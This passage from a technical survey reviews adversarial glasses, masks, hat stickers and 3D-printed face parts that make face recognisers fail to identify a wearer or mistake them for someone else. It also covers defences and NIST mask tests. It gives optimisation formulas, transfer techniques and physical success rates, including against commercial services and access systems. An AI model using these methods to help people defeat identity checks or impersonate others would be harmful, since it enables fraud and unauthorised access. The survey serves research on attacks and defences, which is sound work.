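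Before the attacks, Cohen and Sharif took near-infrared photographs of the volunteers, who also wore glasses frames in these, and included them in the set used to measure accuracy. The defended recogniser identified 99.56% of that set correctly. This partly provides the plain-frame control missing in 2016, although the paper doesn't give a separate figure for the three volunteers.

### When the wearer keeps the old glasses

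The earlier trials had not shown whether an existing pair would still work after an operator retrained the recogniser. Cohen and Sharif tested this too. They took images of people wearing the glasses designed for the undefended LightCNN-DVG and gave them to the other recognisers:

| Recogniser tested | Accuracy without an attack | Dodging with the old glasses | Dodging with new glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
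| LightCNN-DVG trained on rectangles | 99.56% | 63.33% | 96.66% |
| LightCNN, a closely related network | 98.27% | 63.33% | 93.33% |
| ResNeSt, a different architecture | 91.10% | 0% | 100% |

Training on rectangles stopped only about a third of the attacks that had succeeded with the old glasses. Switching to ResNeSt, which had no special defence, stopped all of them. Changing the architecture may therefore do more against glasses already in circulation than training the existing network to resist them. However, ResNeSt was much less accurate, and glasses designed for it fooled it every time. Each cell covers only 30 images from three people, so the equal results in the first two rows may be a coincidence.

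### Why dodging is harder to stop

Dodging leaves more room than impersonation, because the wearer's embedding can move away in any direction. Tong and colleagues express the two aims for recognisers that compare embeddings as

$$\max_\delta d\big(S(x+M\delta),S(x^*)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\delta d\big(S(x+M\delta),S(x_t^*)\big)$$

where $S$ gives the embedding, $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, $M$ confines the pattern $\delta$ to the accessory, $x^*$ is the wearer's stored photograph and $x_t^*$ is the target's. The first distance only has to pass the threshold, while the second has to shrink almost to that of a genuine match.

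The same defence can stop impersonation but not dodging, as an example with invented numbers shows. The match threshold is 0.5. A man scores 0.75 against his own photograph and 0.05 against his target's. His glasses can shift either score by 0.6, so he can dodge or impersonate. Training then halves the effect of the glasses to 0.3. He can still lower his own score to 0.45 and go unrecognised, but he can raise his score against the target's photograph only to 0.35, which is too low to pass as the target.

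Cohen and Sharif measured something similar on image files, but instead of using a threshold they averaged the wrong person's lead over the wearer. For dodging, the defence cut this lead from 0.50 to 0.36, still ample. For impersonation, it cut the target's lead from 0.34 to 0.09, so small differences between images could decide the outcome.

A second obstacle is that glasses cover part of the face whatever is printed on them. If a recogniser learned to ignore the frames completely, the pattern would have no effect, but the recogniser still couldn't use the parts of the face underneath. That might be enough to lower the wearer's match score below a strict threshold, though it would not make them look like a chosen target. At best, training can make patterned glasses no more effective for dodging than plain ones of the same shape.

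### Finding the patch and removing it

An operator can try to clean the image before recognition instead of retraining the recogniser. Wang and colleagues describe several methods. One of them, SentiNet, finds the areas that most influence the recogniser's answer, pastes them onto clean images, and raises an alarm if they cause errors there too. Another method finds the accessory by comparing a suspicious face with a reference photograph of the same person. A passport gate has such a photograph, but a system using a street camera can't select the right one until it has identified the person.

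Other programs remove the patch and pass the repaired image to the recogniser. *IAP* (2025), a paper on patches that are hard to see, describes two. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a network to outline the suspicious area, and PatchZero looks for suspicious pixels one by one.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with rectangle training and their own defence in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. They used an ArcFace recogniser to decide whether two images showed the same person. The faces were 3D reconstructions of celebrity photographs, so a simulated camera could view them from different angles. For each defence, the table gives the success rate of one standard patch method that allows for changes of viewpoint, then that of the strongest attack they tried. They recomputed some of the attacks to take the defence into account.

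| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |
| Training on rectangles | 79.6% | 90%, then 97% | 67%, then 96% |
| SAC | 86.8% | 9%, then 68% | 73%, then 93% |
| PatchZero | 87.6% | 5%, then 93% | 8%, then 90% |
| Moving camera | 89.0% | 1%, then 7% | 2%, then 14% |

PatchZero appears to work very well, but only against patches that weren't designed to evade it. The researchers had trained both removal programs, SAC and PatchZero, on patches of random noise. When they trained them on computed patches instead, SAC improved somewhat, but the strongest attacks still evaded it 86% of the time and PatchZero 98% of the time.

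Training on rectangles lowered accuracy by nearly ten percentage points and helped little when the attacker could inspect the recogniser. Wu's team got much better results, but their recogniser chose among ten people, whereas this one had to tell any two people apart, and the faces here were simulated. It's hard to say which difference mattered most.

The training did help against patterns computed on other recognisers. Successful dodging fell from 44% to 30% with patterns from one of these recognisers and from 35% to 31% with patterns from another. Someone facing a street camera normally has to rely on a pattern computed on a different recogniser, so even a defence that fails against attackers with full knowledge of the system may catch some wearers there.

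The moving camera did best. In this method, a program chooses each new viewing angle and combines what it has seen so far. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) introduced an earlier form of the method, and the newer version takes up to 16 steps. A computed pattern depends on the viewing angle more than a real face does, so seeing it from several angles helps to expose it. The researchers limited the angles so that the camera couldn't turn until the patch was out of sight.

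The test covered only 100 pairs of identities, all in simulation. A fixed street camera also can't change its angle, although a traveller at a gate could be asked to turn their head.

Another approach uses a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) describes DIFFender, which adds noise to the photograph and removes it several times. The patch tends to come out differently each time, which reveals its location, and the model then fills in that area.

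In tests on everyday photographs, FaceNet with DIFFender correctly identified 81.1% of faces altered by one patch method and 60.7% of those altered by another, without losing any accuracy on unaltered faces. But a photograph doesn't show the skin or eyes under a patch, so the generator has to fill the area with plausible features, which may not resemble the wearer's closely enough for a match.

### Certified defences

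All these defences were tested only against known attacks. A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer for a particular image, or that any patch that does will raise an alarm.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchGuard++, which blanks out some of the features its network extracts from an image. The network examines the image in small areas, so a small patch can affect only a few features. If the features form a grid of 14 by 14 cells and a patch can affect at most a block of 4 by 4, there are 121 places where that block could be. The program blanks out each in turn and records the network's answer.

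If the image contains a patch, at least one of the 121 blanks covers all the features it has affected, so the prediction made with that blank depends only on untouched parts of the image. If all 121 predictions agree, the patch can't have changed the result. If they disagree, the program reports a possible attack. This argument applies to any pattern on the patch.

The proof doesn't cover larger patches, and glasses are an awkward shape for it. A block that covers a whole pair of frames also covers the eyes and much of the area around them, so the recogniser has to identify people without those features. If it can't, its answers will differ even when nobody is attacking. An alarm lets staff at a gate stop a traveller, but it doesn't identify anyone, so a person who only wants to stay anonymous in the street may still succeed.

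Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that certified defences were little used in face recognition, possibly because the recognisers are complex and face images contain so much data. The proofs also usually apply to recognisers that choose from a fixed list, whereas most operational recognisers compare embeddings. Research on certificates for image recognition in general continues, for example in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), *MRCert* (2026) and *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026).

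### What hardening costs

The effect on accuracy varied widely. Training on rectangles left the ten-person recogniser's accuracy unchanged at 99.3%. It reduced the near-infrared recogniser's accuracy from 99.80% to 99.56%, which more than doubled the errors, from 20 to 44 in every 10,000 images. In the simulated ArcFace test, the error rate rose from about 11% to 20%. Most of the people affected by these added errors aren't wearing adversarial glasses.

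Training also takes more computing. With 50 PGD steps, each training photograph needs about 50 extra gradient calculations per round, plus the search for a position. Wu's team needed only five rounds, compared with 30 for the original training, but even without the position search, the extra training took about 8.5 times as much computing as the original (5 × 51 = 255, against 30). That is manageable with their 3,178 training photographs, but a single round on a collection such as MS1M-V2, which has 5.8 million, would require 290 million extra gradient calculations.

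Once retrained, a recogniser takes no longer to process a face than before. But the operator normally has to recompute the embeddings of the stored photographs, because the new parameters produce different ones. Removal programs and certified defences, by contrast, can leave the recogniser unchanged but add work for every face that passes the camera. Cohen and Sharif note that existing defences against patches either work only with networks that process small areas of the image or make recognition much slower.

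For immediate use, they suggest having people check that nobody is wearing a facial accessory. They call this relatively expensive, but it requires no retraining and works against every pattern on glasses. It is practical at a border gate, where an officer can ask a traveller to take their glasses off, but hardly in a busy street.

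## Face masks in the pandemic

In early 2020 people in many countries began to wear masks over their noses and mouths to protect against COVID-19. The masks hid much of what recognisers use, though they were not designed for evasion. Border agencies had good reason to identify travellers without asking them to unmask. NIST already ran an ongoing test of recognisers from companies and universities around the world, so it could compare those submitted before the pandemic with those submitted later.

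Mask-wearing in 2020 was a natural experiment in how recognisers adapt to a covering. It was one-sided, because the mask makers weren't trying to defeat facial recognition and didn't respond when the recognisers improved.

### Masks drawn on photographs

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) published the first results in July, in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*. They tested 89 recognisers that developers had submitted before mid-March. They tested only verification, comparing 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States with about a million photographs from applications for immigration benefits.

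A program located key points on the face in each webcam picture and drew a plain mask over the lower part. Some masks were as wide as the face and others were rounder, like an N95 respirator. The top edge lay below the nose, across it or near the eyes. The application photographs showed unmasked faces, as an old passport photograph would.

Ngan and colleagues set each recogniser's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 100,000 pairs of unmasked photos of different people. They kept that threshold when they added the masks, and measured the *false non-match rate*, the share of pairs of photos of the same person that score below it.

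Masks made every recogniser less accurate. The most accurate one failed to match about 0.3% of pairs of photos of the same person when the faces were bare, and about 5% with the largest masks, which covered around 70% of the face. Some others missed fewer than 1% of bare faces but 20 to 50% of masked ones. For the median recogniser, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the misses by 10, one in the usual position by 25, and one reaching nearly to the eyes by 36.

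Drawing the masks onto the pictures allowed a direct comparison of the same picture with and without a mask, which the 2016 glasses trial lacked. But real masks fit less neatly than drawn ones, and a dark mask can make the camera overexpose the skin around the eyes. The travellers were also mostly looking at the camera, so these error rates are probably too low for people walking past a camera in the street.

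### From March to November 2020

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), the second report, came out in November and added 65 recognisers submitted since mid-March. It gives results for successive versions from the same developers. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that an older version missed, then the share that a newer one missed, with wide, light blue masks in the usual position.

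| Developer | Versions submitted | Bare faces missed | Masked faces missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | October 2019, July 2020 | 1.11%, then 0.48% | 64.69%, then 5.39% |
| Fujitsu | February 2020, September 2020 | 1.80%, then 0.78% | 50.52%, then 4.27% |
| Tevian | September 2019, September 2020 | 0.61%, then 0.38% | 50.44%, then 5.47% |
| iQIYI | June 2019, July 2020 | 1.28%, then 0.86% | 28.67%, then 4.45% |
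| VisionLabs | January 2020, July 2020 | 0.34%, then 0.28% | 5.79%, then 3.55% |

Idemia submitted its new version on 6 July, less than four months after the cut-off. NIST did not know which developers had taken masks into account, but Idemia's misses fell twelvefold on masked faces and only about twofold on bare ones, a difference that general progress can hardly explain.

These developers did unusually well. Across all the recognisers, a mask of this kind multiplied the median number of misses by 27.7 before the pandemic and 20.6 afterwards, an improvement of only about a quarter. Rank One submitted two versions during the pandemic, and the later one was worse, with the share of masked faces missed rising from 34.50% in June to 54.52% in November.

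A recogniser that DeepGlint submitted in November 2019 had the lowest miss rate on these masks, at 2.37%. The runner-up, from Paravision, dated from December 2019. So the improvement in 2020 was largely other developers catching up with recognisers that already tolerated masks. An operator whose system failed on masked faces in March could, in principle, have fixed most of the problem by changing supplier.

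Some of the progress came from processing more faces rather than recognising them better. Each submission included its own face detection, and NIST counted a face that produced no embedding as a miss. 3Divi's July 2019 version produced no embedding for 59.9% of faces in these masks, compared with 1.3% for its August 2020 version. Its total miss rate fell from 67.60% to 28.95%, so most of the improvement came from processing faces that the older version had failed to detect or had refused. Idemia's two versions both failed to produce an embedding for 0.7% of faces, so its improvement must have come from later in the process.

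By November, the best recognisers were about as accurate on masked faces as the best recognisers of mid-2017 had been on unmasked faces, a setback of about three years.

### Later results

More recent figures come from *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, by Neurotechnology, a company that sells recognisers. It summarises NIST's continuing test as of 20 December 2023, after 263 submissions. The lowest miss rate was 0.60% for masked faces and 0.13% for bare faces.

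Neurotechnology reports that its recogniser misses 0.75% of masked faces. In NIST's 2020 results, its January version missed 34.50% and its July version 17.68%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one combines five kinds of drawn mask. The company also reports a false-match rate of one in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020, and if that is correct, the improvement is even larger than it looks.

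In 2023, Neurotechnology's recogniser missed 0.21% of bare faces. A mask still raised that rate about 3.6 times, but the recogniser missed fewer than one genuine pair in a hundred even then. A plain mask had almost stopped helping people evade recognition by a good camera at a border.

### Ways to recognise half a face

Developers submit their software to NIST as a sealed package, so the evaluations don't show how any of them achieved this. The most direct method is to draw synthetic masks on ordinary training photographs, much as NIST did for its tests, and keep each person's name attached to the altered copy. Training then moves the embeddings of the masked and bare pictures closer together. Since the pixels under the mask no longer contain information about the person, the recogniser can reduce the loss only by making more use of the eyes, eyebrows and forehead. Sharif's team and Guo's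 had already used the same approach for glasses in 2018.

A developer can also give the eye region its own embedding. Ngan and colleagues outline a system that first checks whether a face is masked. It computes two embeddings for a bare face, one for the whole face and one for the area around the eyes, but only the eye-region embedding for a masked face. If neither face in a comparison is masked, the system compares the whole-face embeddings, and otherwise it compares the eye-region ones. The operator can keep using old gallery photographs but has to process them again. NIST raised its limit for processing a face from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to allow for the extra work, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors*.

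The operator can also change the gallery without changing the recogniser. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, drew masks on copies of the stored photographs and averaged the embeddings of the bare and masked versions. Suppose a person's bare and masked embeddings both have length 1, and the similarity between them is 0.4. Storing their average instead of the bare embedding raises the masked face's similarity to the stored embedding from 0.4 to about 0.84, and lowers the bare face's from 1 to about 0.84.

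The real gain was smaller, because new photographs never exactly match the stored ones. With a 100-layer ArcFace recogniser not designed for masks, the average similarity rose from 0.399 to 0.547 for people in blue masks and fell from 0.732 to 0.682 for bare faces. The average for masked faces therefore moved from just above to well above 0.38, the threshold the same team later used.

Masked photographs in the gallery can also cause false matches. When both pictures showed masks, most recognisers in NIST's November report wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold, presumably because the masks made the people look more alike. The problem is avoidable, since the new versions from Idemia and another developer, Pensees, kept their false-match rates roughly constant with any combination of masked and bare faces.

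### Hiding a face and misleading a recogniser

A mask can lower a match score both by hiding the nose and mouth and by adding its own surface to the image, which affects the embedding. As with glasses, developers can train a recogniser to ignore the surface, but training can't recover the features the mask hides.

The colour of a plain mask can affect recognition even when the mask hides no more of the face. CyberLink's recogniser from July 2020 missed 13.74% of faces in light-blue masks and 42.85% in red masks of the same size and shape. Failures to produce an embedding rose only from 2.9% to 7.2%, so they account for little of the difference. NIST could not explain the effect of colour, but one possibility is that developers had trained mostly on blue and white masks.

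An adversarial pattern on a small patch works almost entirely by misleading the recogniser rather than by hiding the face. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, a computed grey pattern on the forehead made ArcFace reject 80.7% of genuine pairs in digital tests on everyday photographs. A rectangle in the same place without a computed pattern caused only 2.3% to fail, and a piece of someone else's forehead caused 5.7% to fail. Covering the forehead therefore had little effect by itself, because the eyes, nose and mouth were still visible and provided nearly everything ArcFace required for a match.

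The results for FaceNet were less clear-cut. The plain rectangle defeated it in 15.9% of cases, the borrowed forehead in 68.2% and the computed pattern in 86.4%. FaceNet evidently gave the forehead more weight, so it was easier to disrupt without a computed pattern.

This difference affects how much an operator can gain by retraining. Against a covering, retraining can improve accuracy only until the recogniser makes full use of what remains visible. Against a pattern, it can recover more, because the information is still there. But the designer of a pattern can compute a new one for the retrained recogniser, as Sharif's team did with glasses, while someone in a plain mask can respond only by covering more of their face.

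### A pattern fitted to a mask

In 2021 Zolfi's team, at Ben-Gurion and Tel Aviv universities, combined the two effects in one accessory by computing a universal pattern and printing it on a white fabric mask. They tested the mask on people who had played no part in its design. By then masks attracted little attention, unlike most of the accessories in earlier trials.

Fabric bends around the nose and cheeks and looks different from every angle, so a flat pattern pasted onto a photograph would not look like a worn mask. The team therefore used a program that estimates the three-dimensional shape of the face in a photograph. The program flattens the surface of the face into a map, adds the mask, and turns the result back into a picture in which the mask follows the face's shape and angle.

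Before combining the two, the program shifts and rotates the mask slightly at random and varies its brightness and contrast, to allow for poor fit and changing light. It also adds noise. Every step is differentiable, so the team could use gradients to look for the pattern $M$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\left[\frac{\cos\big(f(R_\theta(M,x)),\,e_x\big)+1}{2}\right]+\lambda\,TV(M)$$

Here $R_\theta(M,x)$ is photograph $x$ with the mask drawn on it under the random variations $\theta$, $f$ gives the embedding, and $e_x$ is the stored embedding of the same person. Adding 1 and halving puts the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. $TV$ is the total variation term used for the 2016 glasses. It favours smooth patches of colour, and the team set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.1.

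The average $\mathbb{E}$ makes the pattern universal because it covers 500 photographs of 100 people, and a pattern that works on only a few faces scores badly. On photographs of 200 other people, the finished mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks computed separately for each person lowered it by only about 0.1 more, so these wearers would have gained little from a personal design.

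The pattern looks like the lower half of a man's face, even when the team used only photographs of women to compute it. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that the recognisers may be biased. The resemblance may also explain some of the effect, since the mask covers the wearer's real nose and mouth with false ones. To test this, the team made masks printed with the lower half of an ordinary man's or woman's face. These lowered the average similarity only to about 0.45, so most of the effect must depend on the details of the computed pattern.

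### Thirty people in a corridor

In the physical test, 15 men and 15 women each walked along a corridor seven times in front of a surveillance camera. They walked once with a bare face, once in each of four control masks, once in a paper version of the computed mask and once in a fabric version. The system reported a person as identified after recognising them in seven of ten consecutive frames.

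| Worn on the face | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Randomly coloured mask | 54.76% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with an ordinary man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask with an ordinary woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

These percentages cover only frames in which the system found a face. The plain mask lowered the recognition rate by about 22 percentage points, and the computed pattern on fabric lowered it by another 47. Random colours had no more effect than plain blue, which suggests that a busy shop-bought design would add little.

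The fabric mask concealed 29 of the 30 people. No control mask concealed more than five, even though the ones with ordinary faces kept the wearer unrecognised in about 70% of frames. Recognitions probably came in clusters, perhaps as people approached the camera, so seven often fell close together.

These are strong results for a universal pattern, and the trial had proper controls. But the team computed the pattern on the same ArcFace recogniser that the corridor system used, so this was a white-box test. They also ran the recorded faces through other recognisers and found a similar effect, but these were all ResNets, a single family of network, so this was an easy test of transfer. In the digital tests, the mask computed on the 100-layer network lowered the average similarity to between 0.17 and 0.28 on shallower versions.

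None of the recognisers had special training for masks. Zolfi and colleagues compensated in part by including drawn masks in the stored embeddings and using masked faces to choose the threshold. This made dodging harder, but it doesn't show how the attack would perform against a recogniser like Idemia's new version, which already existed when they published. Training on plain masks might not have helped much, since training on ordinary glasses had done little to stop glasses with computed patterns. A system that compares only the eye regions of masked faces would ignore the pattern, as long as it detected the mask. It is unclear whether it would detect a mask printed with half a face.

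### Painting over the pattern

Zolfi and colleagues tried one defence. They digitally drew a plain blue mask over the computed mask in the video frames and ran the recogniser again. It recognised the wearer in 57.3% of frames, up from 5.72% and slightly above the 53.04% for people wearing real blue masks. The rate may be slightly higher than for real masks because the gallery also contained digitally drawn masks.

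The repair thus removed the pattern's whole effect but not the effect of covering the face, since the rate was still well below the 74.83% for bare faces. It needed no retraining or knowledge of the pattern. The wearer has few ways to respond, because the same blue patch would cover any new design. A pattern might still prevent the program from detecting the mask or placing the patch correctly, but the team didn't test this.

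The method suits masks well because they have a standard shape and position. Finding a patch of any shape anywhere on the face is harder, and in the 2025 simulated tests the strongest attacks evaded two programs designed to do this most of the time. Wei and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that software that removes image noise may neutralise a worn pattern in a similar way.

### Patterned masks and patches since 2021

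FaceSec offers the closest evidence on retraining. Its masks still evaded four of five recognisers most of the time after the recognisers were retrained on worst-case rectangles. But the tests used image files rather than physical masks, and mostly a separate design for each wearer.

The forehead patch of 2025 also goes further because its designers did not need to inspect the recogniser. They built the pattern by trial and error, using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned for about 10,000 queries. Ten people then wore it while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72% of frames, depending on the light and the gallery. FaceNet, which was not used in the design, misidentified them in 92 to 99%, probably in part because it handles altered foreheads poorly.

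A universal pattern can therefore work on a recogniser that its designers never queried, at least when the recogniser is old. FaceNet dates from 2015, and the best recognisers in NIST's mask tests were several years newer. ArcFace still correctly identified the wearers in more than a quarter of frames, so a system that raises an alert after a single match would identify many of them.

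## Accessories aimed at systems the wearer cannot inspect

People who want to avoid recognition in public rarely know which recogniser is behind the camera. The designer of a pattern therefore has to compute it on another recogniser, the *source*, and rely on the pattern transferring to the unknown one. The 2019 glasses transferred fairly well from VGG to OpenFace but poorly in the other direction. Since then, several groups have explicitly designed for transfer, and one has tested its designs on commercial services, phones and door-entry systems.

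### Why patterns transfer and why they fail

Recognisers trained for the same task tend to learn similar features, because the same parts of a face distinguish people whichever network makes the comparison. The patterns computed for accessories offer some evidence of this. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) describes stickers for the front of a hat that came out looking like raised eyebrows, and notes that people also rely heavily on eyebrows to recognise each other. The universal mask pattern of 2021 came to resemble the lower half of a face, and a forehead patch from 2025 lost nearly all its effect when its designers trimmed the edge just above the eyebrows. But each accessory sat on or next to the feature concerned, so it had little else to imitate or disrupt.

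How far a pattern transfers depends on how closely two recognisers agree about which pixel changes matter. Each has its own gradient, the direction of change that affects the similarity score $S$ fastest. If the two gradients are equally long and $\varphi$ is the angle between them, then a small change along the source's gradient has roughly this effect on an unseen recogniser:

$$\Delta S_{\text{unseen}} \approx \cos\varphi \;\Delta S_{\text{source}}$$

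With 1,000 pixel values, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so almost nothing would transfer. Suppose shared features raise the cosine to 0.4. The woman from the first example scores 0.89 with a bare face, and her glasses lower that by 0.5 on the source recogniser. On the unseen recogniser they lower it by 0.2, to 0.69, which is enough to dodge a threshold of 0.72 but not one of 0.35. Real networks are less regular than this example. As with training on rectangles, weakening the pattern harms impersonation more than dodging.

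Differences in training reduce the agreement between recognisers. A recogniser trained on many images of people in hats may rely less on the forehead than one that wasn't. FaceNet and ArcFace can also arrange the same faces differently because they were trained with different loss functions. FaceNet's compares images in threes, while ArcFace's enforces a margin of angle between different people.

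The way a system prepares an image can also spoil a pattern. Komkov and Petiushko's program drew a sticker of 400 by 900 pixels onto a face image of 600 by 600, then shrank the whole image to ArcFace's 112 by 112, which blends neighbouring colours. A system that centres the face differently or keeps a larger crop blends them differently, so a finely tuned pattern may no longer work.

Designers can make matters worse by giving the program too much freedom. With thousands of pixels to adjust, it can overfit the pattern to peculiarities of the source recogniser that no other recogniser shares, and the pattern then does badly on others.

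### Three ways to improve transfer

Most attempts to improve transfer use one or more of three remedies. For dodging, a single formula covers them all:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\cos\big(f_k(A_t(x,G(w))),\,f_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_K$ are different recognisers, and $A_t$ puts the pattern on photograph $x$ under conditions $t$, such as a particular angle and light. $G$ turns a short list of numbers, $w$, into a pattern.

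The sum over $k$ means computing the pattern on several recognisers at once. Suppose one change to the pattern lowers the score by 0.10 on one recogniser but raises it by 0.06 and 0.05 on two others, while another change lowers it by 0.04 on all three. A program using only the first recogniser would choose the first change. That change slightly raises the average score across all three, so a program using all of them would choose the second, which is more likely to work on a fourth recogniser. Wang and colleagues describe a mask for impersonation, RSTAM, that combines several recognisers in this way. The method depends on using varied recognisers, since networks from one family share many peculiarities.

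The average over $t$ favours patterns that work in many simulated views and lighting conditions. Its main purpose is to help the pattern work when filmed by a real camera, but it can also help the pattern transfer to other recognisers, because a pattern that works only with one exact arrangement of pixels scores badly.

The function $G$ restricts the pattern to natural-looking shapes or textures. In GenAP, a method that Wei and colleagues describe, $G$ is an image generator trained on faces. The program adjusts the generator's inputs rather than the pixels, so any pattern that misleads the recogniser has to resemble facial features, which other recognisers are likely to respond to as well.

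Yang and colleagues compared the last two remedies on their simulated heads in 2022. They computed patterns for glasses on CosFace and tested them on all three of their recognisers while varying the light and the angle of the head:

| Method | Impersonation on CosFace (source) | Impersonation on ArcFace | Impersonation on FaceNet | Dodging on ArcFace | Dodging on FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
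| Neither remedy | 31% | 5% | 11% | 68% | 70% |
| Averaging over flat image changes | 60% | 14% | 27% | 72% | 74% |
| Averaging over 3D views and light | 71% | 15% | 28% | 84% | 94% |
| Face generator (GenAP) | 48% | 21% | 33% | 94% | 99% |
| Face generator and 3D averaging | 72% | 31% | 43% | 95% | 99% |

For impersonation, replacing flat image changes with full 3D views helped on the source recogniser but added only about one percentage point on the others. Adding the face generator to the 3D views gained about 15 points on each of the others and almost nothing on the source. Making the simulation realistic and making the attack transfer to other recognisers are therefore partly separate problems.

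The dodging figures probably overstate the patterns' effect. With neither remedy, the glasses dodged ArcFace in 27% of cases when the head only turned sideways, compared with 68% when it also tilted and the light changed. Much of the increase presumably came from the harder viewing conditions, which would also make some people in plain glasses unrecognisable. In the two simplest methods, dodging patterns could also change colours without limit, while impersonation patterns could change them by at most 40 levels out of 255.

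Even so, the best glasses dodged ArcFace in 86% of cases when only the sideways angle changed. Tong and colleagues had found a rate of 3% on their strongest ArcFace recogniser, but that recogniser was closed-set, which made it harder to dodge.

### Four designs worn by people

Four physical designs show how these ideas work outside image files. The first was Komkov and Petiushko's hat sticker in 2019. Yang and colleagues printed the glasses from their simulator, a method they call Face3DAdv. In 2023, largely the same group introduced AT3D, printed pieces of a three-dimensional face, and tested them on commercial products (Yang, Liu and colleagues, *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*). The fourth design, a forehead patch, appeared in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* in September 2025.

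| Design and aim | Source | Unseen recognisers | Wearers | Image files | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvHat, dodging | ArcFace | Other published models | 10 | No results given | Similarity fell by over 0.5 in most cases on ArcFace, and by less on the others |
| Face3DAdv, impersonation | CosFace, for the figures here | ArcFace and FaceNet, on image files | 5 | 72% on CosFace, 31% and 43% on the unseen two | 65 to 72% on CosFace |
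| AT3D, impersonation | ArcFace, MobileFace or ResNet50, on image files | Three commercial services, two phones, two access systems | 50 pairings of wearer and target | 87 to 89% on one commercial service | 39 of 80 attempts on the phones and access systems |
| Forehead patch, dodging | ArcFace | FaceNet; SphereFace on image files | 10 | 81% on ArcFace, 86% on FaceNet | 63 to 72% on ArcFace, 92 to 99% on FaceNet |

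The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. A drop in similarity is not a success rate. The forehead patch's digital figures count failed comparisons between two photographs, while its physical figures count misidentified video frames.

### A sticker on a hat

A paper rectangle bends when wrapped round a hat. Komkov and Petiushko modelled the bend as a parabola, $z = a x^2$, keeping distances along the paper unchanged, and then tilted the curved shape. They varied the curve and tilt slightly during the computation to allow for differences in fit.

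Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a hat with a sticker designed for them. Komkov and Petiushko also photographed each person in the hat without the sticker, so the comparison separates the sticker's effect from the hat's, but not the pattern's effect from that of a plain sticker. With the stickers on, only one person still scored above 0.2 on ArcFace against their own photograph. Scores fell least for the two youngest, aged 5 and 8, whose scores were lower to begin with.

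They give no success rate because it would depend on the threshold, which for ArcFace could be anywhere from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts. A similarity score below 0.2 would evade recognition at any of these thresholds. Four of the wearers also posed with their heads tilted and turned, and in different light. The sticker still worked, but the similarity rose as they tilted their heads back and less of the sticker was visible.

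The transfer test used other recognisers with different architectures, loss functions and training data. The stickers lowered everyone's recognisability less on these than on ArcFace. We can't say how many people would have escaped a match. All the recognisers came from one public collection, InsightFace, so they may well have shared an alignment method, which would have made the test easier.

Yang and colleagues later tested the hat sticker in their simulator. A sticker computed on CosFace achieved impersonation in 39% of cases on CosFace itself, but only 2% on ArcFace and 5% on FaceNet. They attribute the poor results to the sticker's position at the edge of the face crop. The results don't contradict the earlier work, which was about dodging recognition rather than impersonation.

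### Glasses and face parts printed in 3D

Besides averaging over many views, Face3DAdv concentrates on the difficult ones. The program chooses view $i$ and lighting $j$ with probability

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{e^{J_{i,j}}}{Z}$$

where $J_{i,j}$ is the current loss under those conditions and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A view with a loss of 1.5 comes up about 2.7 times as often as one with a loss of 0.5. The benefit was small. On the unseen ArcFace, it raised impersonation from 39.1% to 40.1% when the head tilted up and down.

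Five volunteers wore the printed glasses and tried to pass for a person from a public photo collection. Against CosFace, they succeeded in 65% of cases when they tilted their heads, 69% when they turned them and 72% when the light changed. Yang and colleagues probably computed these glasses on CosFace, because even the best simulated glasses computed on another model reached only 57% against it. If so, the trial shows that the glasses still work once printed, but not whether they work against a recogniser they weren't computed on.

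The trial shows how an accessory's shape affects its chance of passing a liveness check. The Face3DAdv glasses passed a commercial check 86% of the time, compared with 5% for glasses made with GenAP.

AT3D relies more heavily on shape. It starts from a standard statistical model of the human head, which builds a face from an average one:

$$\mathcal{S} = \bar{\mathcal{S}} + B_{id}\,\alpha + B_{exp}\,\beta, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \bar{\mathcal{T}} + B_{tex}\,\tau$$

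$\mathcal{S}$ is the shape and $\mathcal{T}$ is the colouring. The lists $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ set how much to add of each typical variation in identity, expression and skin texture. Together they hold 224 numbers, whereas moving each mesh point separately would involve thousands. The program changes only these numbers, so the result always looks like part of a face. The group then printed a piece covering the eyes, the eyes and nose, or the lower face.

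Accessories covering the eyes and nose were designed using ArcFace and tested, as image files, on a commercial service not used to design them. Impersonation succeeded more often with each restriction on the design. A flat pattern worked in 11% of cases, one averaged over image changes in 36%, a freely shaped mesh in 75%, and the version limited to the 224 numbers in 87%.

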